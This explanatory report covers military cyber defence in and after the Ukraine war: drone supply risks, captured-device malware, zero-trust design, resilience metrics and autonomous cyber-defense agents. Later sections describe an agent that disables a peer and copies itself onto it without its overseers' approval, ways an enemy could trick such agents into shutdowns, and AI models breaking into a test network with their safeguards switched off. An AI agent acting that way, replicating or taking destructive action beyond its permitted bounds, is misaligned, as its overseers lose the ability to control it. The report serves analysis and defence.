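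In February 2026 SpaceX's control of the service helped Ukraine. Russian forces had obtained terminals through unofficial channels and fitted some to attack drones. SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, and unlisted terminals in Ukraine stopped working. Russian units that had depended on the service lost it, as did some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered their equipment.

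Replacing Starlink would be difficult. Eutelsat, a European operator, said in April 2025 that fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine used its OneWeb satellites. Ukraine therefore can't realistically give every platoon a second service for now, but it could give one to the headquarters and gun batteries that the most people depend on. The second service would need its own ground stations and power supply, or a single failure could stop both.

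### Limits on Chinese drones and parts

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned in January 2024 that Chinese law can compel companies to help the state's intelligence services. They pointed out that a Chinese drone manufacturer could collect flight data or introduce new functions through an update. Code signing does not protect a buyer from such an update, because the manufacturer owns the signing key.

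Chinese companies, above all DJI, make most of the world's small commercial drones. Since December 2019, US law has barred the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from buying or operating drones made in China or fitted with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or ground control systems. A law passed in December 2023 extended similar limits to other federal agencies and, from December 2025, to drones bought with federal grants.

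In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it, stopped approving new drone models from any foreign country, along with foreign-made critical parts, including batteries and motors. Models it had already approved remained legal to sell and fly. In January 2026 it exempted drones on a Pentagon list of approved models, and others with enough American content, until 1 January 2027.

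The public evidence of a risk to confidentiality is fairly strong. Many DJI drones broadcast their own position and their pilot's so that authorities can identify them. In 2022, Ukrainian officials complained that Russian troops were using DJI receivers to find Ukrainian crews. A year later, German researchers showed that the broadcasts were unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable radio could read them. Soldiers on both sides have installed modified software that hides this data.

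There is no comparable public evidence that China has used an update to sabotage a foreign drone. In 2019 the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested a special version of DJI's software for government users and found that it did not leak data to the company. That finding applies only to the version tested. DJI could change the software in its next update, so a buyer would have to repeat the test after every update.

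The modified software carries its own risk, because troops who stop trusting the manufacturer's updates have to rely on someone else's. In July 2025 the Russian developers of one such program, called 1001, reported that intruders had broken into the servers that distribute it and displayed false messages on operators' screens. The developers said the software on the drones themselves was safe.

The main objections to a ban are cost and supply. In a 2021 memo reported by the Financial Times, the US Interior Department complained that approved drones cost 8 to 14 times as much as those it had been buying. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that many small American drones in Ukraine were expensive, prone to faults and vulnerable to jamming, and that Ukrainian units had turned to Chinese models. A platoon with one secure drone instead of eight cheap ones may see less of the enemy, and it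 loses all its reconnaissance if that drone crashes.

China can also restrict supply. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio's batteries came from China, and the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone for several months. Supporters of restrictions cite this as a reason to stop relying on Chinese parts, but it is also a reason not to ban those parts before other factories can replace them. China makes about nine-tenths of the strong magnets used in drone motors, so even a motor assembled in Ukraine or Texas may depend on Chinese material.

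Malware and shortages are separate risks, and a rule that treats every part alike does not distinguish between them. A flight controller or radio runs software and handles data, so a malicious supplier could use it to spy on a crew or disable a drone. A bare motor cannot carry malware because it contains only wire, metal and magnets. Its supply could be cut off, but a buyer can reduce that risk by keeping a stock and paying for a second factory. The 2019 law mostly follows this distinction, while the 2025 decision restricts both kinds of part.

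A country-based ban also does not cover suppliers in friendly countries. Quantum Systems is German, and its customers would have encountered the malicious QBase file even if its drones had contained no Chinese parts.

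## Captured devices, stolen accounts and zero trust

In a war, the enemy can capture a working device that may still be switched on and logged in. Someone who steals a company's laptop usually wants to sell it, but a Russian soldier who finds a Ukrainian tablet in a trench can pass it to specialists who want its data. Russia captures drones even more often, since many of the thousands that Ukraine loses each month come down on Russian-held ground.

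### What a captured tablet or drone gives away

A tablet's stored map shows where units were when the tablet last connected. Its contacts and chats reveal names, call signs and habits. It also holds the keys (secret numbers) it uses to encrypt and sign messages, and usually a session token, a long random number that the server issues when a soldier logs in. The tablet sends this token with every later request so that the soldier does not have to retype the password. Anyone who copies the token can act as that soldier until it expires.

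A captured drone holds fewer secrets than a handheld device, but it has no screen lock to protect them. Its flight log may contain the launch point, and its memory may contain its datalink key. An enemy can also keep a captured device running and use its valid signature to send false reports.

Frequent key changes limit how long an enemy can use a captured key. Suppose keys change every 24 hours, a unit reports a lost tablet after six hours, and headquarters cancels its key at once. The enemy can use the key for an average of five and a quarter hours, rather than six, because the key sometimes expires before the loss is reported. If keys changed every four hours, the average would be two hours, and the key would expire even if nobody reported the loss. But every tablet would have to connect six times a day to stay in use.

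The enemy may also have recorded encrypted traffic for weeks in the hope of capturing a key later. To guard against this, a device can calculate each new key from the last with a one-way function and erase the old one. A captured key then cannot decrypt earlier recordings, although old messages stored on the device remain readable.

Remote revocation means telling the rest of the network to stop accepting a device. It is more reliable than ordering the device to erase itself, because a captor can block that order by putting the device in a metal box. Revocation is harder when many radios share one key. If the enemy captures one of 1,024 such radios, the other 1,023 need a new key that the captured one cannot read, and sending it to each separately takes 1,023 messages.

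A key tree reduces that number. Headquarters divides the radios into halves, quarters and so on down to pairs, and gives each group its own key. After a capture, it replaces the ten group keys that the lost radio held and sends the replacements in 19 messages, encrypted with keys that the lost radio does not have. But a friendly radio that is switched off at the time cannot communicate with the others until someone gives it the new keys.

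A tamper-resistant chip stores a key and does the encryption itself, so the key never leaves it. The chip can erase the key after ten wrong PINs or when somebody opens the case. This protects a locked tablet well, but not one that the enemy picks up unlocked, because the chip will sign whatever the tablet sends it. For a drone, the crew can load the key just before launch into memory that loses its contents without power, so the key disappears if the battery comes loose in a crash.

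### The Infamous Chisel malware

In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had stopped Sandworm, a hacker group within Russian military intelligence, from entering the Ukrainian forces' system for exchanging combat data. The group had captured tablets on the battlefield and planned to use the tablets' existing access to spread malware. The SBU found nearly ten malware samples, and its cyber chief, Illia Vitiuk, confirmed to NPR (2023) that there had been "attempts to penetrate these systems".

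The *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand partners, describes how the malware searched an Android device as soon as it started running and then about once a day. It copied data from Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp, browser files, settings for private network connections, the device's key store, and folders belonging to Ukrainian military applications. Every two days it scanned the local network for other devices.

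It also copied the folder of Google Authenticator, an app that generates one-time login codes. These codes are meant to protect an account after someone steals its password, but they offer little protection when the enemy has a device that holds both the password and the codes.

The malware had to replace one of Android's own system programs but had no means of doing so. Someone must therefore have gained a high level of control over the device first, which fits the SBU's account of captured tablets. The malware began its first search immediately, so cancelling a tablet's access the next morning would have protected later data but not what was already stored on it.

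Neither agency published the number of infected devices. The SBU said it had prevented Russia from obtaining sensitive information. This is plausible, but a security service has an interest in making such a claim.

### Messages that keep arriving after the phone is gone

Signal lets people use one account on several devices, and they add a device by scanning a QR code. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report for Google's threat intelligence group, describes how Russian groups tricked Ukrainian soldiers into scanning codes that linked their accounts to Russian computers. Some of the codes appeared on pages that imitated Kropyva, the artillery program. The attackers did not have to break Signal's encryption, because a linked computer receives the account's messages as if it belonged to the owner.

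Russian troops who capture a phone can link its Signal and Telegram accounts to Sandworm's servers themselves. Researchers found a Russian-language website with instructions for doing so. Black told Computer Weekly it was an "extrapolation" that front-line troops used the site, though it is hard to see who else would have needed the instructions.

The link keeps working even if the phone is destroyed. RUSI's *Russia’s Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine’s Frontlines*, also by Black, quotes a Ukrainian expert as saying that after a soldier is killed or captured, "the Russians read all the correspondence in this group for another month". The other members can stop this by removing the missing soldier from the group. A unit could do this routinely when it reports a casualty, and cancel the soldier's other accounts at the same time.

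### Attempts on Delta accounts

Russian hackers have also tried to get into Delta, Ukraine's shared map, through its users. In December 2022 somebody used a defence ministry employee's hacked mailbox to send Delta's users malware that steals information, according to The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*. Despite the headline, the attack was on Delta's users rather than Delta itself. However, the Ukrainian journalist Yuriy Butusov said hackers had gained limited access to Delta earlier that year without obtaining anything important, SecurityWeek reported.

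The disguises have since become more varied. The Hacker News (2026) summarised Google's findings on several groups. One used an Android program that imitated Delta to steal cookies, the small files in which browsers keep session tokens. Another sent Delta-themed messages over WhatsApp, and its Android malware collected files, contacts and possibly encrypted data from battlefield applications. A third disguised spyware as an update for Kropyva.

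In September 2026, Ukrainian soldiers began receiving malware over Signal that posed as DeepStateMap, a popular map of the front line, according to Объектив's *Хакеры атакуют военных ВСУ вируснным софтом в виде карты DeepStateMap* (2026). Ukraine's state communications security service reported fake brigade websites and fake air-raid alert apps in the first half of the year. It also found attackers using compromised Ukrainian news and government sites to infect Apple devices without the owner noticing, according to Militarnyi's *Hackers Create Fake Ukrainian Army Brigade Websites and Air-Raid Alert Apps*. Telling soldiers not to install strange apps would not have stopped infections from these compromised sites.

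A pro-Russian hacker known as PalachPro claimed on 18 November 2026 to have broken into Delta and taken soldiers' personal details and the locations of units. The Russian site Infox repeated the claim without confirming it. A list of names, phone numbers and call signs could come from one infected phone or an old leak, so it would not prove that anyone had broken into Delta.

Official statistics don't reliably show whether these attacks are increasing. The communications security service, SSSCIP, counted fewer attacks on the security and defence sector in the second half of 2025 than in the first, but warned that the fall was misleading because military units handle many incidents themselves.

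### The artillery app and a strike in 2023

It is harder to show that stolen phone data has led to any deaths. The best-known claim, which is disputed, appears in CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* (2016) and concerns an app for the D-30 howitzer. Yaroslav Sherstuk, an artillery officer, wrote the original app, which cut the time to prepare a shot from minutes to under 15 seconds. He said about 9,000 people used it. CrowdStrike found that hackers had spread an infected copy on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014.

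Experts soon doubted that Russia had used the malware to track artillery units, as SecurityWeek's *Experts Doubt Russia Used Malware to Track Ukrainian Troops* reported. In March 2017, CrowdStrike corrected its figure for the losses and deleted a sentence suggesting that the infected app might have contributed to them, according to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017). It still maintained that Russian hackers had put the malware in the app.

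The remaining claim is much narrower than the original one. A drone crew might have used a phone's rough location to decide where to search, but it would not have been precise enough for aiming artillery. Even so, the RUSI article cites the app as an example of Russian intelligence locating artillery units and does not mention the dispute.

According to the same article, investigators traced a deadly strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade in November 2023 to a soldier's hacked Signal account. This claim is more plausible, because the soldiers had gathered for an award ceremony and a chat could have revealed the time and place. But the article does not give the evidence, and a reconnaissance drone or an informer could also have spotted the gathering.

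### One request under zero trust

A network that trusts everyone inside it cannot distinguish a soldier from an enemy holding that soldier's unlocked tablet. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request, including those from users and devices inside the network. If a sergeant in a gun battery taps the record of the Russian howitzer on a tablet, the request goes to a gateway in front of the data, and the gateway checks with a policy server whether to allow it.

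The server first checks the sergeant's identity by sending a random number, which a chip in the tablet or in a separate card signs after the sergeant enters a PIN. If the signature also covers the website's address, a fake Delta page cannot use that signature to log in to the real one. The server then checks whether the army issued the tablet, whether anyone has reported it missing, and whether its software is current and unaltered.

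The system then checks the context of the request. A request from the battery's usual position is normal, but one from 30 km behind the Russian line is suspicious, as is a sudden request for 5,000 records. But if Russian spoofing makes the sergeant's tablet report a position in Russia, a strict rule would refuse a genuine request.

Last, the gateway checks what the sergeant is permitted to do. The sergeant may read targets in the battery's own sector, but may not change a drone's software or download a list of every unit. A 2025 Army memo found that the NGC2 prototype lacked such controls. If the request passes all four checks, the gateway releases the howitzer's record, logs who received it, and repeats the checks for the next request.

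These checks would catch some of the attacks on Ukrainian soldiers. A stolen password fails without the card, and a copied token fails if the server also requires a signature from the original tablet's chip. An unlocked captured tablet passes the identity and device checks until somebody reports it, so the context and permission checks have to limit the damage. None of the checks protect Signal groups, including any Delta data that soldiers discuss there, because Signal messages never pass through the gateway.

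### Partial adoption and the 2027 deadline

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, ran 49 cyber assessments in fiscal 2022, when no command had fully adopted zero trust. It concluded that even partial adoption could help forces carry out critical missions under cyberattack, provided that well-trained defenders supported it. At two or more major headquarters, red teams could not break in or move around even after receiving access to the network.

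This is encouraging, but it does not show how much zero trust helped, because the office did not compare similar headquarters with and without it, and the successful ones had strengthened their networks in several ways. Most exercises also simulated an enemy weaker than Russia or China. Elsewhere, the office found gaps in login checks, control over administrators' accounts and the division of networks into separate parts. It warned that zero trust would not stop attacks carried by radio or aimed directly at the wiring that connects a weapon's computers.

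The Pentagon's strategy of November 2022 lists 152 activities, such as keeping an inventory of devices and encrypting data. The armed services must complete 91 of them, called the target level, by the end of September 2027. The other 61 make up a later, advanced level. By 2024 the Pentagon had credited Flank Speed, the Navy's online office service, with all but one of the activities, so the goals are achievable for users at desks with good connections.

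Progress across the whole department looks slower. In November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, was still looking for a company to build a prototype for managing identities and access. Mitchell (2026) reported in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that DISA called this the "critical first layer" of zero trust. The armed services already check logins with their own identity systems, but with no prototype and less than 11 months left, the department is unlikely to have a common system by the deadline.

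Harper (2026) reports in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, also wants a standard design and expects the Pentagon to adapt too slowly without one. Standardisation would make it easier to revoke a stolen account everywhere at once, but a flaw in the common system would affect everyone.

Hackers reportedly breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform, in late 2026. Experts concluded that zero trust is "a moving target, not an end state" (Bernstein, 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*). A force could complete all 91 activities and still give an administrator's account too much access.

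Weapon systems lag behind office networks in adopting zero trust. In November 2025 the Pentagon issued separate zero trust guidance for operational technology, the computers that run machinery. Many of these computers are too old to run modern login software, and some control equipment that cannot safely wait for a server to respond. On 3 December 2026, Bernstein (2026) reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that defence leaders were working to secure this older hardware. A practical approach for a gun or an aircraft is to leave its internal wiring alone and put the checks in a gateway that all outside data must pass through, although an enemy who plugs directly into the wiring can still bypass them.

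### A platoon cut off from the identity server

Suppose jamming cuts a platoon's satellite link. Its tablets can still reach each other by radio, but not the server that checks identities. If the software refuses every request the server cannot approve, 30 soldiers lose their map while under attack. If it accepts the last approval it received, a Russian soldier with a captured tablet can use the map too.

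The longer a tablet may rely on its last approval, the less often a platoon loses access during an outage, but the longer an enemy may be able to use a captured tablet. Suppose that outages last three hours on average, with many short ones and a few long ones.* With a one-hour approval, the platoon would lose access in 72 percent of outages. With six hours it would lose access in 14 percent, and with twelve hours in only 2 percent. But with a twelve-hour approval, a tablet captured at the start of an outage would work for whoever captured it for up to twelve hours.

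Once the platoon has reported the tablet missing, the main server will refuse it. The captor can then read only what is already stored on the tablet and communicate only with devices that are also cut off from the server. Those devices belong to the platoon, so the captor could still read where it plans to move or send it a false order. The platoon may be the first to know that the tablet is gone, but it has no way to revoke it in a design with one central server.

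Several designs give the platoon more control.

| Design | Friendly soldiers in a long outage | Captor with an unlocked tablet | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict refusal | Lose access at once | Sees only what is already open or unprotected | Lost access |
| Cached approval | Work until it expires | Works until it expires | Very little |
| Local identity server | Work normally | Works until the platoon reports the loss | Power and weight |
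| Signed passes with a revocation list | Work until the pass expires | Can deceive devices without the latest list | Bandwidth |
| Renewal by two leaders | Work if two leaders are within reach | Loses access when the pass expires | Soldiers' time |

A local server holds a copy of the user list and can revoke a tablet's access within seconds. If it draws 20 watts, it uses 480 watt-hours a day, about as much as two standard military radio batteries hold. A vehicle can easily supply that, but the batteries together weigh nearly 3 kg, which is a burden for a platoon on foot. The server would also be valuable to an enemy who captured it, so it should hold only the records of its platoon or company.

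Devices in the field can check a signed pass without contacting a server. Headquarters signs a short statement of who the soldier is and what they may do, and any device with headquarters' public key can verify it. On a jammed link that carries 10 kilobits per second, an ordinary 64-byte signature takes a twentieth of a second to send. The type that the US National Security Agency has chosen to resist future quantum computers is 4,627 bytes and takes 3.7 seconds. Devices can save time by sending the full pass once and then using a shared key for the rest of the session.

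The platoon's devices also need the list of revoked passes. Sending 1,000 pass numbers of 16 bytes each over the same link takes about 13 seconds. A compressed form called a Bloom filter can reduce this to one second, but at that size it wrongly rejects about one valid pass in 100. A soldier whose pass it rejects would have to wait until someone could check the full list.

Renewal by two leaders relies on people in a platoon knowing each other. Headquarters splits a signing key among, say, three leaders' tablets, so that any two can extend a pass together but none can alone. The leaders recognise the soldier's face or voice, which a captor with a tablet cannot easily imitate in person. Renewal takes a minute or two that they may not have, and the safeguard fails if the enemy captures two of the three tablets.

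A force could combine these designs by setting different limits for different actions. Soldiers might keep access to the map of their own sector for a day, since the map becomes less useful to a captor as it ages. Changing a target's coordinates might need a second person's approval after the first hour. Designers could add an emergency override that lets a soldier who is alone call for help, but it should unlock nothing else, because a captor could use it too.

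*The percentages assume an exponential distribution, in which the share of outages longer than *T* hours is *e* to the power of −*T*/3.

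## Continuing the mission after a breach

Login checks and signed updates stop many attacks, but an armed force also needs a plan for those that succeed. Resilience is the ability to keep performing a mission during an attack and to recover afterwards. Kott and Linkov (2021) wrote in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* that the key idea of resilience is to accept that a breach is likely and concentrate on how the system recovers. Abdelzaher, Ayanian and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Toward an Internet of Battlefield Things* that the challenge distinguishing battlefield networks from civilian ones is resilience to a much wider range of threats.

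Protection lowers the chance of a breach, robustness lets a system work normally despite a fault or attack, and resilience lets it continue the mission at reduced capacity and then recover. Suppose a gun battery receives coordinates on a tablet. A firewall that keeps intruders off the tablet protects it. A second tablet with the same data makes the battery robust, because it can lose either one and still work normally. If malware disables both, a resilient battery can take coordinates by voice, fire more slowly for a few hours and then return to normal with clean tablets.

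### Measuring resilience

A common measure is average performance over the mission:

*R* = (1 / *T*) × ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*,

where *T* is the length of the mission and *F*(*t*) is performance at time *t* as a share of the normal level. Suppose cyberattacks hit two networks during a 24-hour mission. Network A falls to 40 percent of normal performance for 6 hours, and network B falls to 70 percent for 18 hours. Their scores are

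A: (18 × 1 + 6 × 0.4) / 24 = 0.85

B: (6 × 1 + 18 × 0.7) / 24 = 0.775.

A has the better score, but suppose the mission depends on one artillery strike that needs at least 60 percent of normal performance. The strike would fail during A's worst six hours, whereas B could support it at any time. With random timing, A would fail one time in four. An enemy who knows the plan can time the cyberattack so that A always fails.

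Planners can give important hours more weight. If the strike takes up A's worst six hours while B is also degraded, B scores higher once each of those hours counts more than twice as much as any other. The ranking also depends on the level the strike needs. If it needs 80 percent, A is safer, because it spends 6 hours below that level and B spends 18.

An average also hides how the system failed and recovered, as *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) points out. Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, used a model that separates the two:

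change in *F* per hour = *B* × (1 − *F*) − *M* × *F*,

where *M* is the strength of the malware and *B* is the strength of the recovery. If *M* is 0.3 and nothing opposes the malware for three hours, performance falls to 41 percent. If the defences then stop the malware and *B* is 0.5, performance is back to 90 percent after about 3.6 hours. Doubling *B* halves that time.

Ellis and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, connected car computers to a simulated military vehicle. They imitated malware that stopped a controller from switching off the engine's cooling fan, which takes about a quarter of the torque available to the wheels. Defensive software detected the abnormal coolant temperature, waited to rule out a passing anomaly, and reinstalled the controller's software. In two attacks, fuel efficiency fell by about 11 percent while the malware had an effect. The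 choice of measure matters here too. If the researchers had measured speed, a vehicle that could still keep up its speed on a flat road would have shown little loss.

### Five ways to keep working

Kott and Linkov warn that each added security mechanism can give an attacker another way in or interfere with the others. They therefore want researchers to measure resilience with and without each mechanism. This applies to all five methods below.

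A force can divide its network into **segments** that exchange data with each other only through gateways. On an open network of 60 computers, an intruder on one can try to attack the other 59. If the network is divided into six segments of ten, the intruder can reach only nine directly. In the malware-spread model, this reduces the number of neighbours without shortening radio range. The gateway to the guns might accept only a target number, coordinates and a time, but a false target in the right format would still get through. A commander can also disconnect one infected segment and keep using the other five.

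Running different software on each server helps to keep a service running, since one working server may be enough. Suppose an enemy has a 10 percent chance of finding a way into any given server program. If two servers run the same program, the enemy has a 10 percent chance of getting into both. If they run different programs with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to 1 percent, but the chance of getting into at least one rises to 19 percent. Variety therefore makes secrets harder to keep if both servers hold them. It also gives technicians two sets of patches to test.

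**Backup links in a set order.** US forces call this a PACE plan, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A gun battery's plan might look like this:

| Link | What it carries | When to try the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Primary: satellite internet | Map, images, chat | No acknowledgement for two minutes |
| Alternate: digital radio | Text and coordinates | Three unanswered messages |
| Contingency: long-range voice radio | Spoken coordinates | No reply at two agreed times |
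| Emergency: motorcycle messenger | Written orders | |

Headquarters and the battery need the same rules for switching links, or one will keep transmitting on a link that the other has abandoned. They also have to send less as they fall back to slower links. At 10 kilobits per second, a 500-kilobyte image takes nearly seven minutes and a 200-byte target message takes a sixth of a second. Under a PACE plan, however, units usually switch when a link goes silent, so an intruder who keeps the satellite link working can send false orders over it without prompting a switch. The battery should therefore also confirm unusual orders by another route.

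**Local copies of data.** A server near the front can hold the map of its own area, so that units can read and update it without the cloud. When the connection returns, the software has to merge the copies. Suppose an artillery battery has marked a howitzer as destroyed, while a drone unit using another copy has recorded it as moved. Keeping the latest entry is risky, because many military clocks take their time from satellite navigation, which an enemy can spoof. A safer method is to count the changes each unit makes to a record. If the counts show that each copy has a change the other lacks, the software presents both versions to an officer instead of choosing one.

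**Return to a known good state.** Technicians disconnect the computer and start it from a small program that malware cannot overwrite. This program checks the signature on a clean copy of the software and installs it. The technicians then restore the data from a backup, replace keys and passwords, and fix the flaw that the intruder used. Finding a clean backup may be difficult. A unit that keeps daily backups for only a week has no clean backup if the intruder arrived three weeks ago.

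Reinstalling software also takes a device out of use. The fan controller in the Army experiment was offline for 20 seconds, during which a drone at 100 km/h would travel more than 500 metres. A drone that had to repair its flight computer in the air would need a second computer to keep it stable.

### Acting on the commander's intent

Backup links and local maps help less if a battery commander must wait for permission to fire. Under mission command, which the US Army and many of its allies teach, commanders explain an operation's purpose and limits and let subordinates decide how to carry it out. An order might tell the battery to stop enemy artillery from firing on a river crossing until 6 a.m., and not to fire east of a certain road because friendly troops will be there. If the network fails at midnight, the battery can continue the mission using its local map.

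The risk of hitting the wrong people grows as that map ages, so the order should also state when the permission to fire expires. The software must support the doctrine too, because a commander has no decision to make if the gun accepts targets only from a central server.

In the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game, the side representing the United States attacked the opposing force's communications. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who led the opposing force, used motorcycle messengers to carry orders and light signals to launch aircraft. His side then sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do. Much of the battle took place in a computer simulation, so the game is weak evidence of how well messengers would work in a war. But it does suggest that a force with a simple, prepared fallback can still coordinate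 an attack after losing its usual communications.

In 2017, US Army officers described an exercise at Fort Irwin in which a cyber and electronic warfare team disrupted the radios of an opposing tank force. The crews had to stop and get out of their vehicles, which made them easier to attack.

Few public reports describe exercises that corrupted data instead of cutting links. During the 2010s, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, complained that exercise planners seldom let simulated cyberattacks have their full effect, because a failed network would disrupt the rest of the training. Staffs therefore had little practice deciding when to stop trusting a map that still appeared to work.

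### A cyber defender on board

An uncrewed supply vehicle has no cyber specialist on board, and jamming may prevent one at headquarters from reaching it. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, argues that such a vehicle needs a program that can detect malware, choose a response and carry it out alone. A NATO research group set out the design in Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. It has five functions, which the infected fan controller can illustrate:

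1. **Sensing:** The agent reads the messages that the vehicle's computers exchange. The fan is running although the engine is cool, so the agent suspects the controller.
2. **Planning:** It compares possible responses. Reinstalling the software leaves the fan without control for 20 seconds, which is safer on a flat road than on a long climb with a hot engine.
3. **Collaboration:** It asks headquarters for a decision, or asks agents on nearby vehicles whether they have found the same problem. If nobody answers, it decides alone.
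4. **Action:** It reinstalls the software and checks whether the fan now switches off. If not, it tries something else, such as blocking the controller's messages.
5. **Learning:** It records the result for use in later decisions.

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes a 28-second fight between an autonomous cyber-defense agent, Blue-17, and malware on the same device. The timings are only illustrative. Blue-17 detects suspicious activity after a fraction of a second and asks headquarters what to do. At three seconds, still without an answer, it asks two neighbouring agents. At 12 seconds it acts alone and diverts the malware's traffic into a decoy system, where it can do no harm. At 23 seconds a reply arrives from one neighbour, Blue-23, with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 is compromised, disables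 it and replaces it with a copy of itself.

An agent that can copy itself to other devices might spread beyond the network it is supposed to defend. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* suggests that several nodes should approve each transfer, and that a copy should delete itself if it detects that it is outside the permitted network. The agent should also never learn to stop asking headquarters just because earlier requests went unanswered.

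Recent experiments have trained much simpler defenders by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn a higher score. Defence research agencies in Britain, the United States and Canada have worked together on AI for cybersecurity since 2024. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) addressed the problem that an agent trained for one network often needs retraining for another. In a simulation with five defenders, copies of one agent protected network segments of different sizes and layouts without retraining.

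*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study funded by the British government, compared ways of scoring agents during training. Agents rewarded only for reaching a clear goal, such as a network free of intruders, could defend better than agents trained with many detailed rewards and penalties. They also used actions with serious drawbacks sparingly, provided they reached the goal often enough in training to learn from it.

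These results come from simulated networks, where an agent may receive cleaner information than a real vehicle could provide. They show that software can learn useful defensive tactics, but not that it could safely control a military vehicle's computers during combat. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of specialists to propose a way of describing how a simulation relates to the real system.

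### Tricking the defender

If an agent can shut down a gun's computer, an enemy could trick it into doing so. The preview of the book that Kott's chapter introduces calls the agent "essentially a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw".

Blue-17's last decision is dangerous because an invalid signature proves only that the sender did not produce a valid one with Blue-23's key. An enemy with a transmitter could send a badly signed message in the name of a healthy agent and get Blue-17 to destroy that agent. The NATO design would prevent this because it allows an agent to take destructive actions only on its own computer.

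Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the chance that an attack is real, *L* the loss if it ignores a real attack, and *D* the damage if it shuts something down without cause. Shutting down is worthwhile if

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If a needless shutdown would do nine times as much damage as an ignored attack, the agent should be more than 90 percent sure that an attack is real before it shuts a system down. But an enemy can plant evidence to raise its confidence above any threshold, so limiting what the agent may do is safer than relying on its judgement. It might block a connection for five minutes on weak evidence, but need two independent signs of an attack before it deletes software. A rule that agents may shut down at most one of a battery's six guns would prevent an enemy who fools them from using them to shut down the whole battery.

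Kott doubts that a person could usefully intervene while the agent is working, because cyberattacks involve too much data and happen too fast. People would instead set the agent's goals and rules beforehand and adjust them later. The argument is convincing for a decision that takes milliseconds, but less so for a gun that has stopped firing, because its crew will notice within seconds. The crew should have a physical switch to override the agent.

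The need for such limits puts defenders at a disadvantage. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Attackers may not care if their software crashes the target, but defenders who crash a system with their own software cause the failure they were supposed to prevent.

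### AI models that break into networks

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had no human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

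| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network with a security company, and the NCSC had reviewed its design. In April, the first model to complete an easier AISI network had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

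Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models for cyberattacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, and an alert defender might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. Real products can also be harder to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded in 39 percent of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, but in none of its most difficult ones.

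Safeguards may not keep this ability from attackers for long. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best freely downloadable models were about as good at cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, downloadable models could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. But AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this comparison whether downloadable models would reproduce the most recent advances.

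Attackers already use less capable models. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, which suggests that ordinary precautions would have stopped many of the attacks.

### What this means for weapons

Zero Energy represents an office network, so the results apply most directly to command networks such as Delta and NGC2, which also depend on servers and user accounts. An AI model in a data centre cannot break into a gun it has no connection to, but an enemy could have the model study software from a captured weapon and then deliver an attack by radio or through an infected maintenance laptop.

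Many weapons wait months for patches. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days after a patch appears to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. An office network that installs the patch after 14 days is safe from that attack, while a weapon that gets it after 180 days is exposed for 150. If AI reduces the attacker's work to one day, the office network is exposed for 13 days and the weapon for 179, an increase of less than a fifth for the weapon. The greater danger for weapons is that AI could let more attackers look for flaws, including ones that have no patch.

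Cheap attacks also make incomplete repairs more dangerous. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using access another model had already gained. If technicians remove one piece of malware but leave a stolen account active, an AI intruder may find the account quickly.

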